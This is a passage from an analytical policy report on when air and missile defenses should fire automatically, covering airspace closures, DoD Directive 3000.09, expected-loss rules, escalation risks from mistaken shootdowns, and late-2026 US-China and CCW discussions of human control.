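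Closing airspace also causes alarm because it may suggest that the government expects an attack or has lost control of part of its territory. A closure in 2014 would have required Ukraine to acknowledge such a loss of control. According to the Dutch Safety Board, states at war rarely close their airspace on their own initiative.

The need for surprise is the hardest reason for leaving airspace open to overcome. A government about to launch an attack cannot warn airlines in time without also warning its enemy. It could close the airspace at the moment of launch if controllers had secret orders ready, but aircraft already in the area would still need time to leave. Once the first missiles have landed, secrecy no longer justifies keeping the airspace open. Iran had four hours to close its airspace after its attack became public.

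Qatar closed its airspace in June 2025, shortly before Iran fired at Al Udeid air base, and reopened it within hours. That is close to ideal, but President Trump said that Iran had given notice of the attack, and it was a single salvo. In the 2026 war, Iran kept firing at the Emirates for weeks. A country under sustained attack has to choose between shutting its airports for weeks and letting airliners fly between salvos.

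Flying airliners between salvos requires fast communication. If controllers close the sky for an hour, arriving jets may have little more than 30 minutes of spare fuel after allowing for a diversion to another airport. Many will have to divert at once, possibly past other air defense crews who are not expecting them. Before traffic resumes, each battery's crew needs to know that airliners are returning and by which routes. An open line between controllers and every battery matters more for this than a notice to pilots.

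### What a restriction adds

In the earlier formula for mistaken shots, closing the airspace reduces the number of friendly tracks, and better identification reduces the rate of false labels. Restricting the automatic mode reduces only the share of false labels that lead to a shot. Suppose 30 airliners are within reach of a battery when an attack begins, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false label. Automatic mode fires at every falsely labeled airliner. When people must approve each shot, they approve 65 percent of these mistaken shots, as in the earlier example.

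| Measure | Airliners within reach | Expected shootdowns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0.030 |
| Human approval only | 30 | 0.020 |
| Closure that removes 90 percent of traffic | 3 | 0.003 |
| Both | 3 | 0.002 |
| Closure that comes too late, with approval | 30 | 0.020 |

Closing the airspace in time protects airliners much more than requiring human approval before a battery fires. If the closure comes too late, only the approval rule still helps, and it can take effect much sooner. A battery commander can change a setting in seconds, while Russia's closure order took minutes to reach the airport it was meant to protect.

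Closing airspace can also make the airliners still in it less safe. A crew that believes the sky is empty will tend to treat any track as hostile, much as the *Gettysburg* crew did when it thought all friendly aircraft had landed. If this raised the chance of mislabeling each airliner from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the three remaining airliners would face the same total risk as all 30 did before (3 × 0.01 = 30 × 0.001 = 0.03). Controllers should therefore tell pilots to leave a closed area and tell batteries which aircraft are still inside it.

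Automatic fire at anything resembling an aircraft should therefore stay off until controllers confirm that the last airliner has left the airspace. At Grozny that would have taken about 13 minutes. In the meantime, the crew could engage slow drones manually, and automatic fire against ballistic missiles only could continue. If officials never close the airspace, or close only the lower part, the restriction would have to last as long as the danger does.

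Drone defense makes airliners harder to protect near airports, because a minimum speed for automatic fire that spares airliners also spares slower drones. A battery could instead fire automatically only at targets below a maximum speed. An Embraer climbing at 200 knots flies at about 100 meters a second, twice as fast as a typical propeller drone. But an airliner about to land may slow to 70 meters a second, and a maximum low enough to spare it would also exempt faster drones.

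Restricting automatic fire modes would not have saved the passengers over Tehran, and probably not those over Ukraine, because human operators fired those missiles. The Tehran operator had no permission to fire, so a stricter order would not have changed much. A lock that only the coordination center could release would have stopped him, but it would also have disarmed the unit when its communications failed, when an attack might well be under way.

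## Who should impose the restriction, and when should it be lifted?

The regional air defense commander is usually the best person to restrict automatic fire, because the commander's headquarters has the widest view of air traffic and can talk to civil controllers. But a ship or battery may be unable to reach headquarters when an attack begins, so its commander needs advance permission to lift the restriction briefly for certain targets.

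### From the government to the console

Four levels of command can affect whether a system fires automatically. The times below are rough.

| Level | What it can change | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Crew | The mode, within their orders | Seconds |
| Ship or battery commander | The mode and any preset rules for automatic fire | Seconds to minutes |
| Regional air defense commander | Weapons control status and engagement authority for every unit in the region | Minutes, if the links work |
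| Government | Rules of engagement, and which systems its forces may field | Hours to days |

Suppose a government wants no automatic fire at aircraft while airliners are flying. It could issue rules of engagement that allow fire at an aircraft only after a hostile act or clear hostile intent. The regional commander would then set the weapons control status to "tight". A battery commander would still have to turn that order into settings, such as semi-automatic mode for aircraft and automatic mode only for ballistic missiles.

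The orders and the settings can easily conflict. The Navy's sample rule from 2001 allows automatic fire at fast tracks labeled "unknown". That rule suits a status of "free", but under "tight" the crew would have to rewrite it to require a "hostile" label.

Such orders have a limited effect because even "hold", the strictest status, lets a unit fire to protect itself. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed they were protecting themselves, so "hold" might not have stopped them. It would restrict a Phalanx gun even less, since nearly everything the gun fires at is heading for its own ship. A restriction therefore has to specify whether it applies to firing in self-defense, as the Air Force's order of April 2003 did.

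Requiring semi-automatic mode is easier to reconcile with self-defense than banning fire, because the crew can still defend itself if someone approves the shot. But it can prevent the crew from defending itself when missiles arrive faster than people can approve shots. A captain who believes the ship is about to be hit will be strongly tempted to switch to automatic anyway, so an order that makes no allowance for this may fail when it is needed.

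*A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a U.S. Army War College study of autonomous weapons, warns against keeping the authority to release them at unnecessarily high levels. Deveraux argues that a trained staff exercises the necessary human judgment when it plans a lawful attack, as it does with other munitions. He also prefers restrictions that fit each mission to sweeping ones. His argument is convincing for a strike planned for one afternoon, but less so for a battery that stays on watch for weeks, because somebody has to revisit the decision as airliner traffic changes. Deveraux himself treats missile defense separately, as people and machines working together.

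### What Directive 3000.09 allows

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

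Air and missile defenses have an exemption from this senior review. It covers "operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems used to select and engage materiel targets" in "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks." "Materiel" means equipment rather than people, so the exemption covers shots at missiles and aircraft. The system must be defending a staffed installation or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft. Exempt weapons still need testing, a legal review and ordinary procurement approval.

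The directive separately exempts weapons that have only semi-autonomous modes. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012, notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that Aegis and Patriot have modes with varying levels of autonomy, so they don't qualify for that exemption. They presumably rely instead on the exemption for defense against fast or massed attacks.

The exemption also requires the officers who run American forces in each region to get specific approval before using a system outside the exempted purposes. A critic could argue that a battery in automatic mode while many airliners are overhead is not defending against a saturation attack, and the Pentagon could reply that the mode is on in case one comes. The wording allows either reading, so it gives a commander little help in deciding when automatic fire should be on. Deveraux complains more broadly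 that the directive explains how to get a weapon approved but offers limited guidance on using it.

The senior review may also have had little practical effect. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of it in cases of urgent military need.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The Pentagon had apparently not published a new version by early December. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defense secretary that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire. He added that the United States could lose access to bases or airspace after such an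 accident, which gives adversaries a reason to provoke one.

The update could clarify what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) reports that American diplomats explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague, because the right level depends on where the weapon operates. That is a reasonable defense, since a Phalanx crew has far less time to decide than a Patriot crew watching a distant airliner. But the vague phrase leaves someone else to set the level for each case.

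Under the current policy, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a specific group that a person has chosen, such as a "particular flight of enemy aircraft," so approving fire on one identified raid might count as semi-autonomous. But Tan points out that the policy doesn't settle what happens if the group breaks up after approval, as when a drone swarm is sent against tanks that scatter before it arrives. A raid of missiles and aircraft can scatter much faster, which is another reason for the approval to expire quickly.

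CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Under that proposal, the directive could cover Patriot's automatic identification even when a person approves every shot.

According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill would write the review process into law and require human supervision, a way to stop an attack, and records of how systems select targets. But the draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. A July bill in the House of Representatives, the *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), would also require human oversight.

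Countries define autonomous weapons differently, so their promises should not be compared by wording alone. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, an article from the U.S. Air Force's Air University, quotes a 2011 British defense ministry definition. Under that definition, an autonomous system could understand "higher level intent and direction", and its individual actions might not be predictable. A Phalanx that fires at whatever meets its preset criteria would not count as autonomous, so a British promise to avoid autonomous weapons would not have restricted its automatic mode. Britain has since revised its policy. The American definition covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action.

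### A break-even rule

Neither the directive nor the British definition tells a commander when automatic fire is worth its risks. Comparing expected deaths gives a simple rule. Leaving the automatic mode on saves lives on balance when

q × A > e × B

where q is the daily chance of an attack that only the automatic mode can stop, A is the number of lives it would save, e is the daily chance of a mistaken engagement, and B is the number of lives that mistake would cost.

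Suppose A is 40, B is 200 and e is 0.1 percent. Mistaken engagements then kill an average of 0.2 people a day. The automatic mode saves that many when q is 0.2 ÷ 40, or 0.5 percent. The mode should be on if such an attack is expected more often than once in 200 days.

| Situation | A | B | e | Threshold for q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 40 | 200 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| No airliners, only friendly fighters | 40 | 2 | 0.1% | 0.005% |
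| Narrower limits on automatic fire | 40 | 200 | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Raid-level approval would save 30 of the 40 | 10 | 200 | 0.1% | 2% |
| Defense of an uncrewed vessel | 0 | 200 | 0.1% | Never worthwhile |

Clearing airliners from the area lowers the threshold a hundredfold, probably more than anyone could achieve by refining the estimates. The last row is awkward for American policy. As Scharre points out, the directive also exempts supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, without requiring that the attack be time-critical or a saturation attack. The exemption is therefore loosest where automatic fire may save no lives, though an uncrewed ship may be protecting crewed ones.

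Data from 2003 provide a rough check on the figure for e. Two mistaken engagements by about 60 Patriot fire units over 30 days come to 0.11 percent per unit per day. But with only two accidents, the true rate could plausibly have been between 0.013 and 0.4 percent, which puts the threshold between 0.07 and 2 percent. The rate would also differ with other traffic, software or crews. The repository of failures and near misses that the Senate committee proposed would help, because near misses are more common than accidents.

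The value of q is harder to estimate because large surprise attacks are rare and the enemy chooses when to launch them. It includes only attacks that would defeat a crew approving its own shots, which probably excludes the missiles that hit *Stark* and *Hanit*. In a crisis, one analyst might put q at 0.1 percent and another at 2 percent, and the rule would lead them to opposite conclusions.

The rule also assumes that a restriction prevents every mistaken engagement. If people would still approve 65 percent of the mistaken shots, as in the student experiment, the restriction prevents only 35 percent of them. The threshold then falls from 0.5 to 0.175 percent, which favors automatic fire.

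Counting the risk of war has the opposite effect. If a mistaken shot had a 1 percent chance of starting a war that killed 10,000 people, that would add 100 to B and raise the threshold to 0.75 percent. The rule also leaves out lost bases, wasted interceptors and the enemy's reactions. An enemy may attack sooner if it knows about the restriction, or try to provoke a mistaken shot, as Gallego fears.

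Higher levels of command also face a greater total risk. If each battery has a 0.1 percent chance of a mistaken engagement each day, a battery commander can expect one about every three years. A government with 60 batteries faces about a 6 percent chance of at least one each day and more than an 80 percent chance over a month. More batteries also save more lives, so the threshold for the restriction doesn't change. But a single mistake by any battery could damage an alliance or start a war, which is a good reason not to leave the decision entirely to battery commanders.

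### When to lift the restriction

An intelligence warning can justify automatic fire even if most warnings are false. Suppose the daily chance of an attack that only the automatic mode can stop is 0.1 percent. A warning precedes 80 percent of these attacks, and false warnings come on 2 percent of other days. After a warning, the chance of an attack that day is

(0.001 × 0.8) ÷ (0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 0.02) = 3.9 percent

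This is well above the 0.5 percent threshold, although about 25 of every 26 warnings would be false. Leaving the mode on for 100 days would cause 20 deaths on average and save 4 lives. Turning it on only after warnings would cause about 0.4 deaths and save 3.2 lives over the same period.

Real warnings are probably less reliable. A warning can fail to reach the crew in time, as apparently happened on *Hanit*, or make a crew more likely to mistake an airliner for a fighter, as on *Vincennes*. An alert that lasts for weeks also exposes airliners to automatic fire for that long, so permission to use automatic modes after a warning should expire unless someone renews it.

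Waiting for the first confirmed launch avoids most of those false alarms but uses up time:

time left = flight time − time to detect and confirm the launch − time to pass on the order

If checking a launch warning takes two minutes and relaying the order to allow automatic fire takes one, a battery has three minutes left to respond to a ballistic missile with a six-minute flight and none for a missile with a three-minute flight. If the order took almost seven minutes to arrive, as Russia's airspace closure order apparently did in reaching Grozny, even the six-minute missile would land first. Sending the launch warning directly to every battery, with permission to switch to automatic fire already attached, would remove most of the relay time.

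The first salvo may be the largest, as it was in the Emirates in 2026. But one confirmed missile may be heading elsewhere, or a crew may easily handle it manually. A false launch report would lift the restriction needlessly. Confirmation of a launch should come from a different type of sensor than the one that first reported it, and should lift the restriction only for the type of missile launched.

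Loss of communications is a dangerous trigger for lifting the restriction, although an enemy may jam radios or destroy a headquarters before attacking. *Gettysburg* and the units that shot down the Tornado and the airliner over Tehran all had weak or broken links. This trigger would permit such units to fire automatically when they knew least about friendly traffic. An enemy could cause a mistaken engagement by jamming a link. The trigger can also come too late, since the radios may work until the first missile hits.

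Letting the ship's captain decide is the fastest option. The captain can see the ship's radar and knows how tired the crew is. But a frightened captain may lift the restriction too early, and one who doesn't expect an attack may lift it too late or not at all. Captains also react to the most recent incident, as the change of rules after the attack on the *Stark* suggests.

A numerical condition could make delegation less dependent on the captain's mood. The commander might switch to automatic only when

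number of incoming missiles > time available for approvals ÷ time per approval

Under the earlier time budget, the crew could manage six missiles flying at 300 meters a second, and a seventh would justify automatic fire. At 900 meters a second, two would be enough to justify it. But if the missiles appear one after another, the crew may use up much of its time before the count is high enough. Decoys or false tracks could also raise the count too early.

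A sensible order would probably combine several of these triggers. The regional commander could permit automatic fire at ballistic missiles after a warning or confirmed launch, and each captain could permit it at fast, low missiles once the crew could no longer keep up with them. Loss of communications alone would not permit automatic fire at anything resembling an aircraft.

### Switching modes safely

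Changing modes can itself cause an accident if people disagree about which mode is on. Directive 3000.09 requires displays that make clear which actions the operator must take and which the system will take, show the system's status, and give clear procedures for turning functions on and off. These requirements are sensible, but headquarters also needs to see each unit's actual mode, because the officer who ordered launchers to ready in 2003 was at a command center.

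The order should specify the setting required instead of using a general word such as "ready" or "alert". For example, a regional commander might order, "Automatic against ballistic missiles only, manual approval for everything else, until 0600." Each crew would repeat the order, change the setting and then report the setting shown on its display.

Repeating the order matters when many units switch together. If each of 60 batteries has a 99 percent chance of making the change correctly, there is a 45 percent chance that at least one gets it wrong. If reporting back catches nine out of ten errors, that falls to about 6 percent. Frequent changes create more chances for error, so commanders should avoid lifting and restoring the restriction every few hours unless the danger has changed.

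Crews also need to rehearse the switch in both directions, with airliners on the screen, the captain out of the room and a radio link broken. Trainers should record how long each change takes and how often someone is mistaken about the mode. Deveraux proposes certifying the people who plan for and use autonomous weapons, and creating a mishap database like the one for aviation safety. Both measures would suit air defense crews. Realistic testing may be harder to get, because the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut its operational testing office by two-thirds. The Senate draft would make that office responsible for ensuring that these weapons work in realistic conditions.

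Anyone at the console should be free to stop automatic fire immediately, but should have to report it. Without that report, a ship can end up like *Hanit*, with its defenses off and a captain who doesn't know. Starting automatic fire should take more authority than stopping it, except under conditions headquarters has already approved.

Crews and engineers also have to decide what happens if the links fail. The Senate draft calls for fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. Manual control works well for a battery watching airliners, but less well for a ship that has seconds to stop several missiles. For a crewed unit, a reasonable default would be semi-automatic mode against aircraft, with automatic fire still available against fast missiles at close range. The system should return to that default when permission for wider automatic fire expires, but warn the crew beforehand so that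 they can extend the permission if they are under attack.

An unattended launcher needs a stricter default. Scharre notes that the 2023 directive dropped an earlier requirement for people to be at the same location as a supervised autonomous weapon, where they could shut it down by hand. If the only link to an unattended launcher fails while the launcher is in automatic mode, nobody is supervising it. Under the directive, a system that can't keep an engagement within the intended time and area must end it or ask an operator for more input. With no operator to ask, the launcher should stop firing, even though an enemy could then disarm it by jamming the link.

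## Would restrictions calm a crisis, and could rivals rely on them?

Restricting automatic fire could calm a crisis by preventing some of the mistaken shots that might start a war. The effect is probably modest, because defensive fire normally ends once it has destroyed the incoming object, and governments have usually had time to think before responding to a shootdown. Rivals could not safely rely on each other's restraint, because neither can see which mode the other's crews have chosen.

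### From a mistaken shot to a war

The fear of a war at machine speed comes partly from a stock market crash. *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*, an April 2015 Defense One article, describes the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when an automated stock trade interacted with high-speed trading programs and the Dow Jones lost nearly 10 percent of its value within minutes. It warns that malfunctioning autonomous weapons could spiral out of control in a similar way and cause a "flash war".

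For air defenses, the argument has four steps. A system in automatic mode shoots down a rival's aircraft by mistake. The rival's government believes the shot was deliberate, or dares not assume otherwise, and strikes the battery or ship that fired. The first government treats that strike as an attack and hits back. All four have to happen:

chance of war = chance of a mistaken shot × chance the rival thinks it deliberate × chance the rival strikes × chance of a counterstrike

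Suppose the chance of a mistaken shot during a crisis is 5 percent and the other three chances are 50, 30 and 50 percent. The chance of war is then about 0.38 percent, or 1 in 270. An approval rule that stops 35 percent of mistaken shots, as in the earlier example, lowers it to 0.24 percent. Halving the chance that the rival misreads the shot lowers it to 0.19 percent. With these invented figures, a quick and believable explanation reduces the chance of war more than a change of mode does.

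Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, call this accidental escalation, in which a state commits an escalatory act without intending to, for example because of a malfunction. They distinguish it from inadvertent escalation, in which a state acts on purpose but does not realize that it has crossed a rival's red line. If a captain approves a shot at a drone over disputed water and badly misjudges the reaction, the escalation is inadvertent, and restricting the automatic mode would not have prevented it.

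Scharre points out that a flaw in one weapon exists in every weapon of the same type, so many could fail at once. This makes the second step more likely, because a government that lost aircraft to three different batteries within an hour would find it hard to believe the losses were accidental.

### What followed three shootdowns

The shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655 comes closest to testing the argument, because an American ship killed citizens of a country it was already fighting. Iran called the attack deliberate, but the United States admitted responsibility the same day, and President Reagan expressed regret. Iran took its complaint to the UN Security Council and later to the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled the case in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims.

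Iran also had few good military options, because it was exhausted after almost eight years of war with Iraq and the U.S. Navy had defeated its forces in a day of fighting that April. About two weeks after the shootdown, Iran accepted a UN ceasefire with Iraq. Some historians think the shootdown helped persuade Iran's leaders that the United States was entering the war against them. If so, it may have shortened the war.

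Retaliation can also come late and in secret. When a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in December 1988, investigators at first suspected that Iran had paid for it in revenge for the US Navy's downing of Iran Air Flight 655 that July. A court later convicted a Libyan intelligence officer, and the Iranian theory remains unproven.

Ukraine International Flight 752 is a weaker test. Iran hit an airliner leaving Tehran, and most of the people aboard were Iranians or had ties to Iran. Canada and Ukraine lost citizens, but neither was a party to the confrontation. Iran and the United States had both signaled within hours of Iran's missile strike that they wanted to stop. Iran denied the shootdown for three days before admitting it, which damaged its government at home and led to protests. If the aircraft had been an American transport, three days of denial would have been much more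 dangerous.

Azerbaijan is far weaker than Russia and trades heavily with it, so it responded to the loss of Flight 8243 through diplomacy. President Aliyev demanded an admission, punishment of those responsible and compensation. Three days after the crash, Putin apologized that the incident had happened in Russian airspace but did not say that Russia had hit the aircraft. Relations were poor for much of 2025, partly because of other disputes, until Putin gave a fuller account that October and the two countries issued their joint statement in April 2026.

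In all three cases, people had days to decide on a response. Nobody had a system that would retaliate by itself, and the state with the strongest grievance either was weaker than the state that fired or did not want to fight. Horowitz and colleagues find more generally that accidents have often raised tensions between countries but have not led to escalation. They add that nuclear-armed states spent heavily on preventing unintentional escalation, so its absence may be due more to that effort than to any natural tendency of crises to cool.

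Three cases cannot establish that the risk is small. If each mistaken shootdown had the same independent chance of starting a war, three without a war would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a chance as high as 63 percent:

1 − 0.05^(1/3) = 0.63

If only Flight 655 counts as a real test, the upper limit on the chance that a mistaken shootdown leads to war is 95 percent. Showing that the chance is below 1 percent would take about 300 mistaken shootdowns in a row without a war. The three cases also involved airliners, and people probably fired in at least two of them, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if a machine shot down a rival's military aircraft.

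### Defensive fire and automatic retaliation

The comparison with the flash crash is weakest at the point where one action triggers the next. In a falling market, each automatic sale lowers the price and can set off more sales. An interceptor destroys an object and usually gives the other side's machines nothing to react to. The difference depends on *k*, the average number of new shots that each shot provokes:

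expected total shots = 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *k*), if *k* is below 1

If *k* is 0.2, one mistaken shot leads to 1.25 shots on average, including itself. If *k* is 0.9, the average is 10. If *k* is 1 or more, the expected number of shots has no limit except ammunition or a human decision to stop.

*k* should be close to zero for two air defenses that are far apart, because each fires only at what approaches it. It rises when the two sides' forces mix, because an interceptor flying toward a rival's ship could look like an anti-ship missile, and a pilot who detects a targeting radar may fire at it, as the American F-16 pilot did in 2003. A system that automatically fired back at the launcher would raise *k* to 1 or above.

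A ban on automatic retaliation would do more for stability than a ban on automatic defense, and it would leave a state less exposed to attack. Defenders have no time to deliberate when a missile is seconds away, but they can usually delay a strike on the battery that fired it. The exception is a state that expects to lose its own launchers if it waits. Horowitz and colleagues argue that states in that position, especially those worried about their nuclear forces, will find risky automation most attractive.

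Defensive fire could still escalate a crisis by killing an aircraft's crew. Reconnaissance aircraft fly close to a rival's defenses when tension is high, and some carry more than a dozen people. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 without Moscow's approval, killing the pilot. President Kennedy's advisers had earlier favored attacking a missile site if a U-2 was shot down, but Kennedy waited. People decided to shoot in that case, but an automatic system could create the same situation.

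In September 2018, a Syrian air defense crew firing during an Israeli air raid shot down a Russian Il-20 reconnaissance aircraft, killing all 15 aboard. Russia blamed Israel for putting the aircraft in danger and sent Syria more advanced air defenses, but did not attack either country. Restraint was much easier because Syria was Russia's ally.

Losing an uncrewed aircraft seems to be less provocative than losing a crewed one. After Iran deliberately shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump approved strikes and then called them off, saying the expected deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of a drone. Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) describes an experiment in which groups of players faced the same crisis but lost either a crewed aircraft or a drone. Those who lost a drone retaliated less. A limit on automatic fire therefore matters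 most where crewed aircraft patrol.

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame closer to the flash-war argument. Players controlled forces with various autonomous settings in a future Asian crisis, and the speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. But this was one exploratory game, with no comparison game using slower systems, so it can show how escalation might happen but not how likely it is. Players also changed the autonomous settings to signal resolve. If real commanders did this, turning on the automatic mode could itself become a threat, but only if the rival learned of it.

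### A restrained defense as a target

The main objection to restraint is that an enemy who knows about it may attack. In the earlier time budget, about 1.6 of eight fast missiles get through if the ship fires automatically and 7.2 if a person has to approve each shot. An attacker who cannot be sure which mode the ship will be in can expect:

missiles that get through = 1.6 + 5.6 × chance that the ship is still restrained

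If the attacker needs four hits to put the ship out of action, the attack looks worthwhile only when that chance exceeds 43 percent. A secret restriction that the crew can lift in seconds may keep the chance below this threshold. A public, unconditional promise to require approval for every shot would push it toward 100 percent. The restrictions that would most reassure a rival would therefore also most reward a surprise attack.

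A reliable defense can also give leaders time, because a government that expects to survive a first salvo has less reason to strike first or to fire at every doubtful aircraft. Similarly, Horowitz and colleagues argue that a nuclear-armed country confident that it can retaliate after an attack can tolerate missing some warnings, and so need not rely too heavily on automated ones. They also expect some uses of automation to give decision-makers more time in a crisis.

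This argument has limits. A strong defense may tempt its owner to attack, because the defense would weaken any retaliation. The benefit also depends on the defense working when missiles arrive, which does not require automatic fire at aircraft in the weeks before. If a commander allowed automatic fire only at ballistic missiles, an attacker relying on those missiles would gain little, and the restriction would still protect reconnaissance crews.

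The objection is strongest against a blanket promise that covers fast anti-ship missiles, because an attacker could plan a raid around it.

### A setting that outsiders cannot see

Arms control inspectors can count launchers by satellite or on the ground, but they cannot check a firing mode that way because it is a software setting. A Patriot battery has the same trailers and missiles, and its radar searches the same area, whether or not it is in automatic mode. An inspector in the control shelter could confirm the setting, but the crew could change it a minute later.

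A rival also learns almost nothing from seeing that a battery has not fired at anyone. If requiring approval lowers the daily chance of a mistaken engagement from the earlier figure of 0.1 percent to 0.065 percent, a battery in automatic mode would go 100 days without a mistake 90.5 percent of the time, and a restrained one 93.7 percent. A rival that began with even odds that the battery was restrained would raise its estimate to only 51 percent after 100 days without a mistake.

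A government can show restraint visibly by moving batteries away from a border, keeping ships farther out or leaving launchers unloaded. But these steps weaken the defense much more than changing the fire mode does, and reversing them can take hours or days.

After a shootdown, records like the *Vincennes* tapes could help a government show that the shot was a mistake, especially if the system also logged every change of mode. A navy could make later tampering detectable by giving a neutral body a digital fingerprint of each day's log, which would not reveal the log's contents. The fingerprint would not prove that the log was accurate to begin with, and few navies would want to show a rival how their defenses behave.

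### What rivals could agree on

Since nobody can verify whether a defense system is in automatic mode, rivals would do better to agree on behavior that both can observe and on what to do after an accident.

| Measure | What a rival can check | What it could prevent | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared policy | The wording only | Misunderstanding about when a system may fire | Crews can change the mode in seconds |
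| Notice of closed zones | Whether the notice appeared and traffic left | Aircraft straying within range | The rival rejects the closure |
| Distance-keeping rules | Positions, by radar | Approaches that look like attacks | Many missiles can strike from beyond the limit |
| Incident hotline | Whether somebody answers | Retaliation for a mistake | Nobody answers, or nobody believes the message |
| Joint inquiry | Recordings and wreckage | A long dispute over blame | It comes too late to stop a quick reprisal |

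A declared policy is the easiest restriction to issue. A state might announce that its ships will not fire automatically at aircraft above 3,000 meters. Pilots could then stay safe by staying above that height, and an attacker would learn little of use, because ships can detect a missile at that height from far away. But the announcement would reveal part of the rule for automatic fire, and a rival could not confirm that the rule was in force.

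Closing a zone works better over a state's own territory than over the open sea, where a rival may deliberately fly through it to show it does not accept the claim. The notice closing the zone can then cause the encounter it was meant to prevent. The notice should at least describe what will happen to an aircraft that enters, so that the rival does not mistake a warning for the start of an attack.

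Rules about keeping distance have the longest record. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union barred their ships from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other. It set no minimum distance, partly because a fixed limit can invite provocations. For air defense, though, a minimum distance would give crews time to decide. An aircraft flying at 250 meters a second from 40 kilometers away needs 160 seconds to reach a ship, which is enough for a radio call and a considered decision. Both sides could also see violations on radar, which is not possible with restrictions on firing modes.

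Hotlines can help a rival decide whether a shot was deliberate, but only if the other side answers. In February 2023 the Chinese defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Israel and Russia had a line for avoiding accidents over Syria when the Il-20 was lost, but Russia complained that Israel's warning had come less than a minute before the raid. Israel disputed Russia's account.

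After a mistaken shot, a useful message could state which unit fired, that the shot was an error, and that the unit has stopped firing at aircraft. Restricting the automatic mode at that moment would make the message more believable because the rival could watch whether the battery fired again, even if it could not see the setting. Regulators took a similar step after the flash crash by introducing "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices plunge, and Defense One proposes human circuit breakers for autonomous weapons.

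A joint inquiry takes months or years, but promising one can help immediately by giving an angry government an alternative to retaliation. International civil aviation rules already provide for inquiries into airliner crashes, but they do not cover military aircraft, so rivals would need a separate agreement to investigate the loss of a reconnaissance plane and its crew.

### Where states stood in late 2026

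As of early December 2026, no international agreement in force limited when air defenses may fire automatically, and the main proposals did not mention their firing modes.

The United States and China came closest to a relevant arrangement. At a White House summit in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called these "SI incidents", from the administration's term "super intelligence", while China's State Council called them "AI incidents" (as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit produced no formal AI agreement.

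Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats the plan as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation. She does not count it as arms control because it has no enforcement or verification. Since the plan does not rely on verification, it is a reasonable model for air defense, where verification would fail.

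It is doubtful that the planned U.S.-China AI incident channel would carry news of a mistaken shootdown. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it on 10 November as a way to warn rapidly of serious AI incidents, and said the talks would also cover how to assess advanced models before their release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Patriot and Aegis have fired automatically for decades using preset rules. Horowitz and colleagues class such rule-based software as an early form of AI, but officials focused on advanced models may not consider it AI.

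The two governments have also promised human control in general terms. In 2024 they agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China's account of the September 2026 summit, which Lonergan quotes, includes the statement that "AI must be kept under human control". After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, the U.S. government announced that both wanted people involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The promise may not restrict automatic mode at all, because a captain who switches Aegis to automatic has made a human decision.

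Wider talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. A group of government experts under the treaty spent three years on lethal autonomous weapons. In *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the group's chair, Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, listed how to treat existing defensive systems among the controversial points in 2025.

The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. A system still counts if a person has set the target's parameters, or if the system only destroys objects. Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx seem to fit this description, although the draft leaves room to exclude some types of systems later.

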